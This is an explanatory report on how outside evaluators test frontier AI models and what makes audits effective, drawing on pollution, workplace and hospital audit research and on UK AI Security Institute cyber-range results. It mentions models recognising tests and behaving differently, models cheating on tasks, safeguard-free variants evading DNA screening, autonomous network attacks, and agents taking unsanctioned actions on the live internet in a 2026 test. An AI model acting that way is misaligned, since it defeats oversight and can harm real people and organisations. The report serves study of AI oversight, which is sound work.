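# External testing of frontier AI models, judged by what makes audits work

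## Who tests frontier AI models, and what an effective audit requires

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets the cutoff at one year behind the state of the art, so a model can lose the label as other models improve. A developer is the company that trains a model and decides on its release, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta or xAI.

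Since 2023, organisations outside these companies, known as external evaluators, have also tested the models. Some belong to governments, such as the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Nine countries and the European Union have worked together on the science of such tests since November 2024, according to the *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Other evaluators are private, such as the nonprofits METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) and SecureBio, which tests what models can do in biology. OpenAI named the UK and US government bodies, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs as its outside testers in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025). Andrew Freedman, who runs the nonprofit Fathom, estimates that there are a few dozen external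 evaluators worldwide.

### Why outsiders test

Developers also test their own models, but then the company that profits from a fast release judges whether the release is safe. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on internal safety teams to narrow a test or sign off early, as well as the risk of groupthink in a close-knit team. Outsiders may also know things that the company does not. For example, a government institute can draw on secret intelligence about likely attackers. Customers, insurers and governments would also like information from someone other than the seller.

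Outside tests seem to change models. OpenAI says in *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* that work by American and British government testers led to concrete improvements in its systems. But this is a developer's account of its own conduct, the kind of claim outside checks are meant to verify.

It is also hard to learn much from a test result about how a model behaves outside the test's specific settings, as Alex Mallen of the nonprofit Redwood Research explains in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. Evaluators worry too about evaluation awareness, in which a model recognizes that it is being tested and may behave differently as a result. Mallen still thinks evaluators can learn a good deal from the findings. He cites fairly strong evidence that when current models cheat on a task, they are not pursuing a long-term goal.

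### The pledges at Bletchley and Seoul

On 2 November 2023, at the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, ten countries, the European Union and ten companies (counting Google and Google DeepMind separately) backed the statement on testing in the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). They accepted that frontier models should be tested before and after deployment for harmful capabilities, especially in national security and public safety. The UK launched its AI Safety Institute as its contribution, aiming to have tests ready for the models due in 2024.

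As chair, the UK government summed up the result as an agreement on "state-led testing of the next generation of models before they are released". The statement itself is weaker. No company committed in it to hand over a particular model by a particular date, and the governments mostly "recognise" a role or "plan" to play one.

The pledges made for the Seoul summit went further. On 21 May 2024, sixteen companies, including Samsung Electronics, Zhipu.ai and the large American developers, agreed to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France, setting out which capabilities or risks trigger which safeguards. Each also promised to set thresholds at which a risk becomes intolerable and, in the extreme case, not to develop or deploy a model if it could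 not keep the risks below those thresholds.

The Seoul wording on outside testers is loose. Companies should consider the results of external evaluations "as appropriate", and they promise to explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing their models, their frameworks and their adherence to those frameworks. A company could keep that second promise by disclosing that it involves no outsiders.

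Frontier AI companies wrote their own thresholds and kept the right to judge whether they had crossed them. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) finds that developers retain discretion at key decision points, that most have no mechanism for independent oversight of safety decisions, and that some commitments have weakened without clear justification.

### How a pre-deployment test runs

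Most outside evaluators get only the access an ordinary user has, Brundage and colleagues found in their December 2025 survey of the field. A select few do pre-deployment testing, which takes place before the developer releases the model to the public. Such a test starts with an agreement, but there is no common contract. The terms are typically written for each case and confidential, and regulators and the public rarely see them. Developers bring in assessors "at the times and depths" they think most useful, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), which describes practice among the industry body's member firms. Payment also varies. SecureBio, for example, asks some companies to cover its costs, takes no money for other engagements, and never lets funding depend on the results.

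The British AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* lists the institute's early priorities as misuse in chemistry, biology and hacking; effects on society; systems that act on their own; and the strength of safeguards. A private evaluator's scope is usually narrower.

The developer then gives the testers access to the model. For a pre-deployment test, they need checkpoints, which are snapshots of a model still in development, and preferably the launch candidate, which is the version the company expects to release. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it supplied both for o3.

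Evaluators also ask for a version without safeguards, because a refusal shows that the safeguards worked that time but reveals little about what the model could do for someone who got around them. One task in SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* was to design genetic sequences that evade the screening tools of companies that make DNA to order. The launch candidate of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from June 2026, refused outright. A variant with neither filters nor trained refusals found a known way past one commercial screening algorithm on the large majority of attempts, though the method would be inconvenient for a criminal to use.

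During the test period evaluators move from cheap methods to expensive ones. The AI Security Institute described three tiers, which it called a work in progress:

- Automated tests, mostly sets of questions and computer tasks that software can score, take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting.
- If those results cause concern, specialists try by hand to draw out more of the model's abilities and to break its safeguards. This takes another one to two weeks.
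- A large jump in capability calls for full expert attacks on the model and perhaps a human uplift study, which compares people who have the model's help with people who do not. This can take several weeks.

The usual schedule looks tight compared with these figures. Dave Kasten of the nonprofit Palisade Research told NPR that evaluators often get 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release. That is enough time for the automated tier and perhaps hurried manual work, but hardly enough for an uplift study. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard of minimum working conditions that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days.

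The tasks have changed too. Many earlier evaluations asked the model questions as a chatbot user would, according to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026). SecureBio also gave GPT-5.6 Sol longer tasks, such as rebuilding a published biological AI tool from the paper describing it. The model's versions averaged 82% of the original tools' performance.

The evaluator shows a draft report to the developer, who comments on it and can ask for redactions, the removal of material before publication. SecureBio lets developers identify confidential business information but gives them no authority to hide poor performance or unfavourable findings, and it tells readers whether redactions materially affect its conclusions. Other evaluators may have accepted weaker terms.

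The developer makes the release decision. At best, the findings lead to repeated rounds of fixes and further tests before that decision. The findings are then published, usually in a system card, which is the developer's report on a model's capabilities, tests and safeguards. Brundage and colleagues note that system cards sometimes don't name the outside evaluators and often omit the methods. Some evaluators also publish their own reports.

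The steps do not always come in this order. SecureBio tested GPT-5.6 Sol's capabilities before release but ran its main test of the model's biology safeguards after a limited set of trusted organisations already had access. The model refused 66% of high-risk prompts, while the best models on that test refused more than 90%. The restricted release limited the exposure, but the initial decision to release could not have been based on that result.

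### Testing, reviewing and auditing

Testing a model produces a score, or an observation such as the evasion of DNA screening, and somebody still has to decide what that result means for safety.

A review of safety practices examines how a company reasons from test results to a decision, who may stop a release, and how well the company protects a model from theft. It can also cover internal deployment, which is a developer's use of a model in its own work. This use often begins before any public release, so a test timed to the launch may come too late to cover it. Such reviews were rare by the end of 2025. Brundage and colleagues list METR's review of a report by Anthropic on the risk of sabotage by its models, and an outside review of OpenAI's safety work on gpt-oss.

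An audit checks a company's claims or conduct against a stated standard and reaches a conclusion. "The model scored 68%" is a test result, while "the company followed its published policy in these respects and broke it in that one" is an audit finding. The distinction is not sharp, since Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of the sabotage report among the first audits at the lowest of their four proposed assurance levels.

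Nearly all the work since 2023 has been testing. The Bletchley statement dealt with testing models, and the UK set up its institute to build public capacity for testing and to research AI safety. Tests are also easier to arrange, because many need only access to the model, while a review needs internal documents and interviews with staff. Developers also describe the task as testing. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) defines third-party assessments as evaluations of models, and the Frontier Model Forum explicitly excludes broader auditing and regulatory compliance from its account.

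The usual technical explanation is that nobody yet knows how to certify a model as safe. The AI Security Institute judged the science "too nascent" to certify models as safe, and defining in advance which results would cross a danger threshold was still one of its long-term goals. This is a good reason not to issue safety certificates, but a weaker reason not to audit companies. An auditor can check whether a developer ran the tests it promised, or guarded its models as it claimed, without settling whether the models are safe.

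### Five questions for every arrangement

Research on audits in other industries suggests five conditions under which outside checks change behaviour. Each condition gives a question to ask about any government test, private review or audit under law.

| Condition | Question | Met | Partly met | Not met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanctions | Does a bad finding cost the developer anything? | A rule, contract or buyer attaches a cost, such as a fine, a blocked release or a lost customer | A cost may follow, but only if the developer chooses to bear it or the public makes a fuss | The developer can carry on as before |
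| Disclosure | Can outsiders judge the findings and act on them? | The evaluator publishes methods, results and limits, and marks any redactions | Outsiders get a summary or the developer's version | Nobody publishes the findings |
| Independence | Who controls the choice of evaluator, its pay, its scope and its conclusions? | The developer controls none of the four | The evaluator controls its conclusions, but the developer controls something else on the list | The developer controls the conclusions |
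| Unannounced access | Can the evaluator inspect what the company has had no chance to prepare? | The evaluator has a right to choose time and place without warning | The evaluator has standing access to some systems, or free choice within an agreed period | The developer sets the date and supplies the material |
| Measurable targets | Did a pass mark exist before the test? | Two competent testers would apply it alike | A threshold exists in words, and testers must judge whether the results reach it | The results have no threshold to meet |

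In a standard pre-deployment test, the developer picks the date and supplies the version, so it always knows about the test in advance. Unannounced access would keep the developer from preparing, but the model might still detect that it is being tested (evaluation awareness) and behave differently.

Whether a target is measurable is also harder to judge than it looks. One of OpenAI's two definitions of its Critical level of cyber capability requires a model to find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. This is a real, written threshold, but two competent testers could disagree about how many systems count as "many" and which ones are hardened, so on its own this wording is rated "partly met".

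### Timeline, November 2023 to September 2026

- 2 November 2023: Governments and companies at Bletchley Park back testing before and after deployment, and the UK launches its AI Safety Institute.
- 21 May 2024: Sixteen companies agree to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments for the Seoul summit.
- November 2024: Governments establish the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which later changes its name.
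- 7 February 2025: The UK government adds further organisations to the list of Seoul signatories.
- 14 February 2025: The UK institute becomes the AI Security Institute.
- 4 August 2025: The Frontier Model Forum publishes its account of third-party assessments.
- 19 November 2025: OpenAI sets out its approach to external testing.
- January 2026: Brundage and colleagues publish their proposal for frontier AI auditing.
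- 29 May 2026: OpenAI publishes its playbook for third-party evaluations.
- 26 June 2026: OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to a limited set of trusted organisations.
- July 2026: The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science issues its best-practice document for third-party evaluators.
- September 2026: OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, which meets its Critical threshold for cyber capability.
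- Mid-September 2026: Anthropic announces that evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture will work inside the company with employee-like access.
- 29 September 2026: Six companies sign a White House document that includes a pledge to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator.

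## What audits in other industries show

Much of the case for the five conditions comes from a two-year experiment that tested a reform of pollution audits at textile factories in Gujarat, a heavily industrial Indian state. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) describe it in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. They changed who chose and paid the auditors, checked how often the auditors misreported, and then measured how much the factories polluted.

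### The Gujarat audit experiment

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat ordered plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm. Auditors visited each plant for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in its wastewater and chimney gas, and sent their report to the plant and to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. The rules were strict on paper. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certification for inaccurate reports. A plant that submitted no audit risked closure and the loss of its water and electricity.

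But each plant chose its own auditor and paid it directly. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) per audit, while the researchers estimated that properly auditing a textile plant cost about 40,000. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements. The regulator considered the reports useless for enforcement and barely reviewed them. Industry then sued unsuccessfully to end the audits, arguing that the regulator did not follow up on them.

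The experiment covered 473 plants, mostly textile factories, in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The researchers left 240 plants in the ordinary system and moved 233, chosen at random, into a new one with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool of money raised for the study paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit.
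- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, with the same methods at the same spots, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds of such a back-check, but the visits themselves came without warning.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

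Late in the second year the researchers also ran back-checks at plants in the ordinary system, without telling the auditors, so they could compare reported and actual pollution in both groups.

| Measure | Plant chose and paid its auditor | Researchers assigned the auditor and the pool paid |
|---|---|---|
| Readings that auditors falsely reported as within the limit, all pollutants | 29% | about 5% |
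| Auditors' readings for airborne particles that fell between 75% and 100% of the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Back-check readings for airborne particles in the same band | 19% | 14% |

The reform removed about 80% of the false "compliant" readings, but auditors in the new system still reported a suspicious number of values just under the limit.

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution again at both groups of plants. Pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower on average at plants in the new system (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the drop was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero.

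The dirtiest plants made nearly all of these cuts. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could easily be chance. The average depends partly on a few plants in the ordinary system with extremely high readings. When the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, the estimated effect shrank from 0.21 to 0.11 standard deviations. They argue that the extreme readings are real, because those plants had records of violations and other samples from them were also far above average. Even so, the evidence that auditors became more honest is stronger than the evidence that factories became cleaner.

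The worst polluters probably responded most because the regulator already punished extreme violations. It issued a closure warning or cut off electricity in under 10% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit by less than half, but in over 70% of cases where a plant was at more than ten times the limit. The threats were real, since about a tenth of the plants that submitted audits had lost their utilities at least once in the year before the experiment. The reform gave this regulator honest information to act on. Duflo and colleagues limit their claim to cases where plants know that the regulator imposes strict penalties.

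The researchers put the cost of the reform at about $1,300 per plant and its benefits at $7,300, but they call these figures far from definitive. The regulator was persuaded, and on 23 January 2015 it adopted random assignment of auditors and double-checks of their work, according to 3ie, a nonprofit that supported the study.

### Which part of the reform worked

Every plant in the new system got the whole package, so the experiment shows only the combined effect, and nobody knows what each part contributed. To test the parts separately, the researchers would have needed many more plants.

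They also doubt that the parts would work alone. If a central pool pays the auditor but the plant still picks it, the plant can shop for a lenient one. If an outsider assigns the auditor but the fee doesn't cover the measurements, the auditor may still invent them. Without back-checks, the auditor can pocket higher pay or share it with the plant. And if plants do the hiring, the threat of back-checks has to outweigh the business an auditor gains from a reputation for leniency.

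Some evidence bears on individual parts of the new system. When pay for accuracy began in the second year, the pollution that auditors reported in the new system rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the ordinary one. This suggests that the bonus had an effect of its own, but the researchers didn't randomize its timing, so something else that changed at the start of that year could explain the rise. The evidence for back-checks is weaker. Auditors who had recently had one reported more accurately at plants in the ordinary system, perhaps because they realized that someone might check them there too.

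Some audit firms worked in both systems at the same time, and they reported compliance 18 percentage points less often at plants assigned to them than at plants that had hired them. The same firms reported more truthfully when their income did not depend on pleasing the plant, so the reform did not work simply by attracting more honest firms.

### Readings just below the limit

Auditors in the ordinary system tended to misreport by just enough to make plants appear compliant. They reported 93% of plants as within the limit for airborne particles, mostly by a narrow margin, while back-checks found 59% of plants above it. A reading just under the limit probably attracts less attention than a very low one.

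The back-checks did not cluster below the limit as the auditors' readings did. They would have if the clustering had an innocent cause, such as plants cleaning up just enough to pass, or officials setting the limit at a level that most plants could already meet. The back-checks also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported. Auditors who wrote down a default figure saved the cost of measuring, so some clean plants got no credit.

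The researchers could show that the reports were false because there was a numerical limit and a standard way to measure. Without these, a stricter auditor could have disagreed with a lenient one who called a plant "satisfactory", but could not have proved the rating false. However, dishonest auditors could also use the limit to choose which number to report. A pass mark therefore needs an independent second measurement, particularly when many results fall just on the passing side.

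### Why more inspections did little

At the same time, the team ran a second experiment in Gujarat, on the regulator's own inspections. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, expected plants to pollute less if inspectors came more often. According to J-PAL's *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, the experiment covered 960 highly polluting plants. The researchers randomly assigned 481 to extra visits, with one inspection guaranteed in the first quarter of the year and a two-in-three chance of another in each later quarter. The regulator inspected the other 479 as before.

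Inspections more than doubled, but compliance rose only slightly. Some plants that would have been just above the limit moved to just below it, but pollution did not fall broadly. The plants had installed the filters and scrubbers that the regulator required, and these worked well when someone ran them, so equipment was not the obstacle.

The regulator was already visiting the worst polluters, sometimes ten times a year, while half of the plants got less than one visit a year. Extra visits assigned at random therefore went mostly to plants whose violations the regulator would not punish severely. *More Precise Regulation can Lower Pollution in India*, published in Microeconomic Insights, reports that an average plant would escape a penalty even if the regulator inspected it every day.

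They also modeled how the regulator chooses which plants to inspect. In simulations, inspections that the regulator directed cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. This estimate comes from a model rather than a field comparison, but it does count against choosing plants at random when the regulator has some idea which ones pollute heavily. The regulator's information was still poor, because officials judged a plant's whole year from a couple of spot checks of about thirty minutes each.

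The two experiments are a little hard to reconcile. If the regulator already knew the worst polluters, it is unclear why more honest audits made them clean up. Perhaps three audits a year, each lasting a day, gave the regulator evidence that half-hour visits could not. Or perhaps the few extreme plants in the audit experiment made the effect look larger than it was.

### When compliance pays

The economics of law enforcement offers a simple rule that helps to explain both experiments. For a company that cares only about money, compliance pays when:

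chance of inspection × chance of detection × chance of punishment × penalty > gain from the breach

The chance of detection here means the chance that an inspection, if it happens, uncovers the breach. The chance of punishment is the chance that a breach, once uncovered, leads to a penalty. The penalty can be a fine or any other sanction.

In a hypothetical example, an AI developer has promised to run a set of safety tests but would gain $10 million by skipping them and releasing its model early. The penalty for skipping them is $100 million.

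| Invented case | Inspection | Detection | Punishment | Expected penalty | Does compliance pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every step works fairly well | 50% | 80% | 50% | $20 million | Yes |
| Punishment hardly ever follows | 50% | 80% | 2% | $0.8 million | No |
| Punishment hardly ever follows, but inspection is certain | 100% | 80% | 2% | $1.6 million | No |
| Punishment hardly ever follows, but inspection and detection are certain | 100% | 100% | 2% | $2 million | No |

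Because the factors are multiplied together, one that is close to zero makes the whole product small. With a 2% chance of punishment, the developer gains a net $8 million by breaking its promise, even if the inspectors are perfect. At the original rates of inspection and detection, raising the penalty alone would restore the incentive to keep the promise only if the penalty exceeded $1.25 billion, and if the chance of punishment were zero, no penalty would be large enough.

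This is roughly what happened in the inspection experiment, where researchers doubled the chance of inspection for plants that had almost no chance of serious punishment. In the audit experiment they raised the chance of detection, and the plants that responded were those already likely to be punished.

The rule applies to auditors too. In the ordinary system, an auditor gained repeat business by misreporting and faced little risk of being caught or penalized. The reform reduced that gain. Its back-checks made detection more likely, and its accuracy bonus meant that an auditor caught misreporting would lose money.

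However, companies don't always calculate like this. Some obey a rule simply because it is a rule, and others break it because they never noticed the problem. An inspection can therefore help even when the expected penalty is small.

### Workplace inspections and sanctions

Workplace inspections in California seem to have had a larger effect than the extra visits in Gujarat. From 1996 to 2006 the state's safety regulator, Cal/OSHA, randomly chose some firms in dangerous industries for inspection. Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson compared 409 of these firms with 409 similar firms that had no inspection. Levine (2012) presented the results to a committee of the US Congress in *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*.

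Inspections reduced injuries by 9.4% a year and the cost of injuries by 26%, with evidence that the improvement lasted at least five years. They caused no detectable loss of jobs, sales or creditworthiness.

Earlier researchers had mostly relied on the injury logs that companies keep for the regulator. But inspectors often order a company to keep better logs, which can make an inspection appear to cause injuries. Levine's team used workers' compensation claims instead. Comparing the number of AI incidents before and after an audit could be misleading in the same way, because a company that looks harder for incidents will probably find more.

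The main objection to the California study is that its comparison was less random than the title suggests. Reviewers for the US Department of Labor rate the evidence as "moderate" in a review with the same title, *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*. The researchers didn't have the list the regulator drew names from, so they built a comparison group of firms in the same industries and regions. Inspectors also had some discretion over which of the chosen firms they visited. The two groups had similar injury trends beforehand, which supports the comparison, but they may have differed in other ways.

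The same three researchers later studied a federal programme that chose workplaces for inspection by a proper lottery. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections* covers 13,251 especially hazardous workplaces between 2001 and 2010. Being chosen for an inspection reduced injuries serious enough to keep people off work by 3%, and by 4% at the workplaces inspectors actually visited. If inspections did nothing, chance would produce a result this large about 7% of the time, so Arnold Ventures, which funded the research, calls the evidence "highly suggestive" rather than strong. About a quarter of the workplaces that lost the lottery were inspected within the next three years anyway, which probably hides part of the effect. Still, a typical safety inspection probably achieves less than the California figure suggests.

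Neither study isolates the effect of sanctions, because no one varied the fines at random and inspectors bring advice and attention as well as the threat of a penalty. Levine suggests that firms may have fixed a cited violation, learned something from the inspector, or become more aware of safety. The studies support inspections by a body with enforcement powers, but they don't show how much of the effect would remain without those powers. In Gujarat, pollution fell most at the plants most exposed to penalties, which points more specifically to sanctions, though nobody randomized the penalties there either.

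### Surprise visits

The case for unannounced access seems obvious, since a company that knows the date can prepare for the visit. Danish critics of hospital accreditation, in which surveyors check hospitals against national standards, said that announced visits showed an "arranged reality".

Ehlers, Simonsen and colleagues (2017) tested the complaint in *Unannounced versus announced hospital surveys*. They invited all 30 public hospitals in Denmark, and 23 agreed. They randomly assigned 12 to unannounced visits and 11 to announced ones. They expected surveyors to find less compliance on the unannounced visits, but found no difference in how well the two groups met the performance indicators, according to a 2017 summary of the paper on PSNet, a US government site on patient safety.

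With only 23 hospitals, the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. The hospitals had also volunteered and knew that a surprise visit might come, so those in the unannounced group may have prepared for months. The trial compared what surveyors found on a visit, so it can't show whether years of possible surprise visits would change how a hospital runs.

Surprise inspections should matter most for things that a company could change quickly if it were warned, such as whether a factory's filters are switched on. They should matter less for things that take longer to change, such as how well a hospital's staff are trained.

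In the Gujarat audit experiment, plants in both groups knew the dates of their audits in advance, and only the back-checks came without warning. The reform still produced more honest reports, which suggests that surprising the auditor may matter more than surprising the company.

### Publication

Disclosure lets the public penalize poor performance without an official having to act. Customers who see a low hygiene grade in a restaurant window can eat elsewhere, and households that read a bad water-quality report can complain to their supplier.

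The Gujarat experiment did not test the effect of publishing audit reports. Auditors sent their reports to the plant and the regulator, and the dirtiest plants still cut their pollution. It seems that a finding doesn't have to be public if it reaches someone who can punish the company. If nobody has that power, publication may be the only way for a bad finding to have consequences for the company, because customers, insurers and investors can't react to a report they never see.

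None of the experiments above compares published findings with unpublished ones, so this part of the argument is inferred from the deterrence rule. The same reasoning suggests that publication would fail if readers couldn't understand the findings or had no way to act on them. For example, a customer who depends on one supplier might renew the contract even after reading a damning report.

### What carries over to frontier AI

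Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not hold in other sectors, though they believe auditors have poor incentives to tell the truth in every market for third-party audits. The mechanisms seem more likely than the numbers to apply to frontier AI. It is plausible that evaluators will report more frankly when the developer doesn't choose or pay them, that someone needs to check the evaluators, and that more testing will do little if bad results have no consequences. But there is no good reason to expect an 80% fall in misleading reports from AI evaluators, or a 9% fall in AI accidents. There is also no evidence that today's AI evaluators misreport nearly as often as Gujarat's auditors did.

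Gujarat had hundreds of plants for about 40 audit firms, so an honest auditor who upset one plant could work for another. Frontier AI has few companies, so an evaluator that upsets one developer may lose a large share of its possible work. Random assignment also offers less protection when the same few evaluators and developers keep meeting. Duflo and colleagues note that concentrated markets can give auditors a stronger reason to guard their reputation, but that recent American history suggests reputation is not enough without regulatory oversight. They also suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business, as is probably the case in frontier AI.

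Money may not be the main source of pressure on AI evaluators. Some take no fee from developers but still depend on them for early access to models. A payment pool like Gujarat's would leave that dependence in place.

Because there are few frontier developers, a government could inspect all of them, so a low chance of inspection need not weaken the audits. The lesson about targeting would then apply within each company, where inspectors could focus on the systems and decisions that look most dangerous.

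The lack of an agreed way to measure AI models is a harder problem. Back-checks worked in Gujarat because two teams could measure the same pollutant at the same outlet with the same equipment. If two teams test a model for dangerous biological knowledge and get different results, one may have asked better questions, so the gap wouldn't prove that anyone lied. Evaluation awareness makes such gaps even harder to interpret. Back-checks could still work for narrower claims. A second team can rerun the same test on the same version of a model, or repeat an audit of whether the developer kept its promises, and two competent teams should mostly agree.

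Levine's team could count injuries at hundreds of firms and see whether inspections reduced them. AI catastrophes will hopefully be too rare for such a comparison, so researchers will have to study intermediate outcomes, such as whether a developer fixed a weakness or delayed a release. A good record on these may not mean that a catastrophe has become less likely.

Penalties that come only after the harm are also weaker deterrents when the harm is a rare disaster, because a company can't pay more than it owns and may doubt that the disaster will ever happen. Gujarat's regulator could save its harshest penalties for plants that polluted at many times the limit, because there is still time to act after a river is polluted. For a model that could help someone build a weapon, the penalty has to come earlier, for a breach such as skipping a test or releasing a model that exceeds the developer's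 own threshold.

Finally, frontier models change quickly. A textile plant's pollution stays much the same from one season to the next, but a developer may replace its model within months, so a slow audit could describe a product that nobody uses any more. Although a second pollution auditor cannot measure the same smoke as the first, a developer can keep an exact copy of the model that the first evaluator tested and give it to a second. This only works if the developer also preserves the surrounding software and safeguards, since a change to either can alter what the model does for its users.

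## The UK AI Security Institute's tests

The AI Security Institute, which the UK launched at the Bletchley summit, is a research organisation inside the British government. It is the best-funded state body of its kind in the world, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Developers do not pay the institute, but it can test only the models they agree to hand over.

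### A state tester without legal powers

The institute works under voluntary agreements. It cannot order a company to submit a model, and it cannot delay a release. If a result worries its staff, they can advise the developer and warn ministers, but neither the institute nor ministers can make the company act.

*Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026 by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, found that the UK still had no legislative framework for frontier AI and that the institute "is not a regulator". The committee concluded that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to models before release, disclosure of incidents, or any action when the institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. It credited the institute's work so far to that cooperation and to the institute's ability to attract talented staff, and thought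 both needed protection.

### The 32-step network attack

The institute has measured the hacking abilities of AI models since 2023. Its staff first questioned the models in a chat window and later set them capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to break into a system and retrieve hidden data. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, succeeded at expert-level challenges 73% of the time, according to the institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. No model could complete any challenge at that level before April 2025.

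Each challenge tests a single skill, while a real attack on a company can take dozens of steps across many machines. The institute therefore built cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for a model to attack. One, "The Last Ones", imitates a corporate network and takes 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to full control of the network. The institute estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete them. It gave each model up to 100 million tokens per attempt (a token is a short chunk of text that a model reads or writes).

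Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16.

Anthropic then gave the institute a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which finished the first range in 6 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished it in 3 of 10. The institute published both results in May 2026 in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. The newer checkpoint also solved a second range, "Cooling Tower", which focuses on industrial equipment, in 3 of 10 attempts. The earlier checkpoint had got stuck in Cooling Tower's ordinary office systems.

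In the institute's earlier pre-deployment test, GPT-5.5 finished "The Last Ones" in 1 of 10 attempts, according to OpenAI's system card for the model. Neither the system card nor the institute's May post explains the change from 1 to 3.

The ranges are easier to attack than a well-run company's network because nobody defends them during the attack and a model is not penalized for setting off an alarm. The AI Security Institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended business networks by itself once someone had given it access, but could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. On the other hand, the models were still improving as they approached the token limit, so an attacker who used more tokens might do better than the models did in the institute's tests.

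### What ten attempts can establish

Ten attempts are very few. If the attempts are independent and a model has the same chance of success each time, the standard 95% confidence interval for 3 successes in 10 runs from about 7% to 65%. The two ends come from the binomial distribution:

- At a true success rate of 6.7%, a model would succeed three or more times in ten attempts only 2.5% of the time.
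- At a true success rate of 65.2%, it would succeed three or fewer times only 2.5% of the time.

The same method gives these intervals for all four results:

| Model tested on "The Last Ones" | Completed attempts | 95% interval for the true success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| GPT-5.5, before release | 1 of 10 | 0.3% to 45% |
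| GPT-5.5, as reported in May | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |

The intervals for the two Mythos checkpoints overlap heavily, but that doesn't settle whether the checkpoints differ, so Fisher's exact test is used to compare them directly. One checkpoint finished 3 attempts and the other 6, out of 10 each. If they were equally good, any 9 of the 20 attempts were equally likely to be the successful ones, which gives 167,960 possible combinations. In 62,120 of these, the split is at least as uneven as 3 and 6. Two equally good checkpoints would therefore produce a gap at least this large about 37% of the time, far above the usual 5% cutoff. For GPT-5.5's results of 1 and 3, the figure is about 58%.

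That does not show that the two Mythos checkpoints are equally good. The newer one is probably better, since it also solved the range that its predecessor had failed to solve. But if the true success rates were 30% and 60%, the institute would need roughly 40 to 50 attempts with each checkpoint to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Each attempt can use up to 100 million tokens, so the test would be large and probably expensive.

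For some decisions, the fact that a model can finish at all matters more than its exact success rate. An attacker who can try five times has an 83% chance of at least one success if the true rate is 30%, and a 30% chance if it is 7%. This assumes that early failures don't alert anyone, which is more plausible on an undefended range than in a real company.

The average number of steps also measures how far failed attacks got, which the count of completed attacks does not. A model that reaches step 31 and one that stops at step 2 both count as failures, so a ranking based on average steps is probably more reliable than one based on so few completions.

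The easier tests had nearly stopped being useful for measuring the strongest models. The institute's narrow cyber suite, which tests skills separately, includes six tasks that would take an expert at least eight hours. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. Without that limit, success rates were so high that the institute could no longer calculate how long a task had to be before the models started to fail. It is now building harder ranges with active defences.

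A completed attack on "The Last Ones" is easy to recognize, so two testers would count the same successes. But nobody had set a number of successes at which a developer would have to hold back a model. OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 below its Critical level partly because the model had not carried out novel attacks on hardened targets. The institute's range was not hardened, so even ten successes out of ten would not have met OpenAI's definition of Critical.

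### Tests that reached the live internet

In July 2026, AI agents (models working by themselves over many steps) took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet during one of the institute's own tests, according to its *Incident Report*, published that August. The actions were aimed at real people and organisations and occurred in 10 of the test's 122 runs. The institute's staff were comparing two cyber ranges by running seven models on them. To see the models' full abilities, they had given them open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse.

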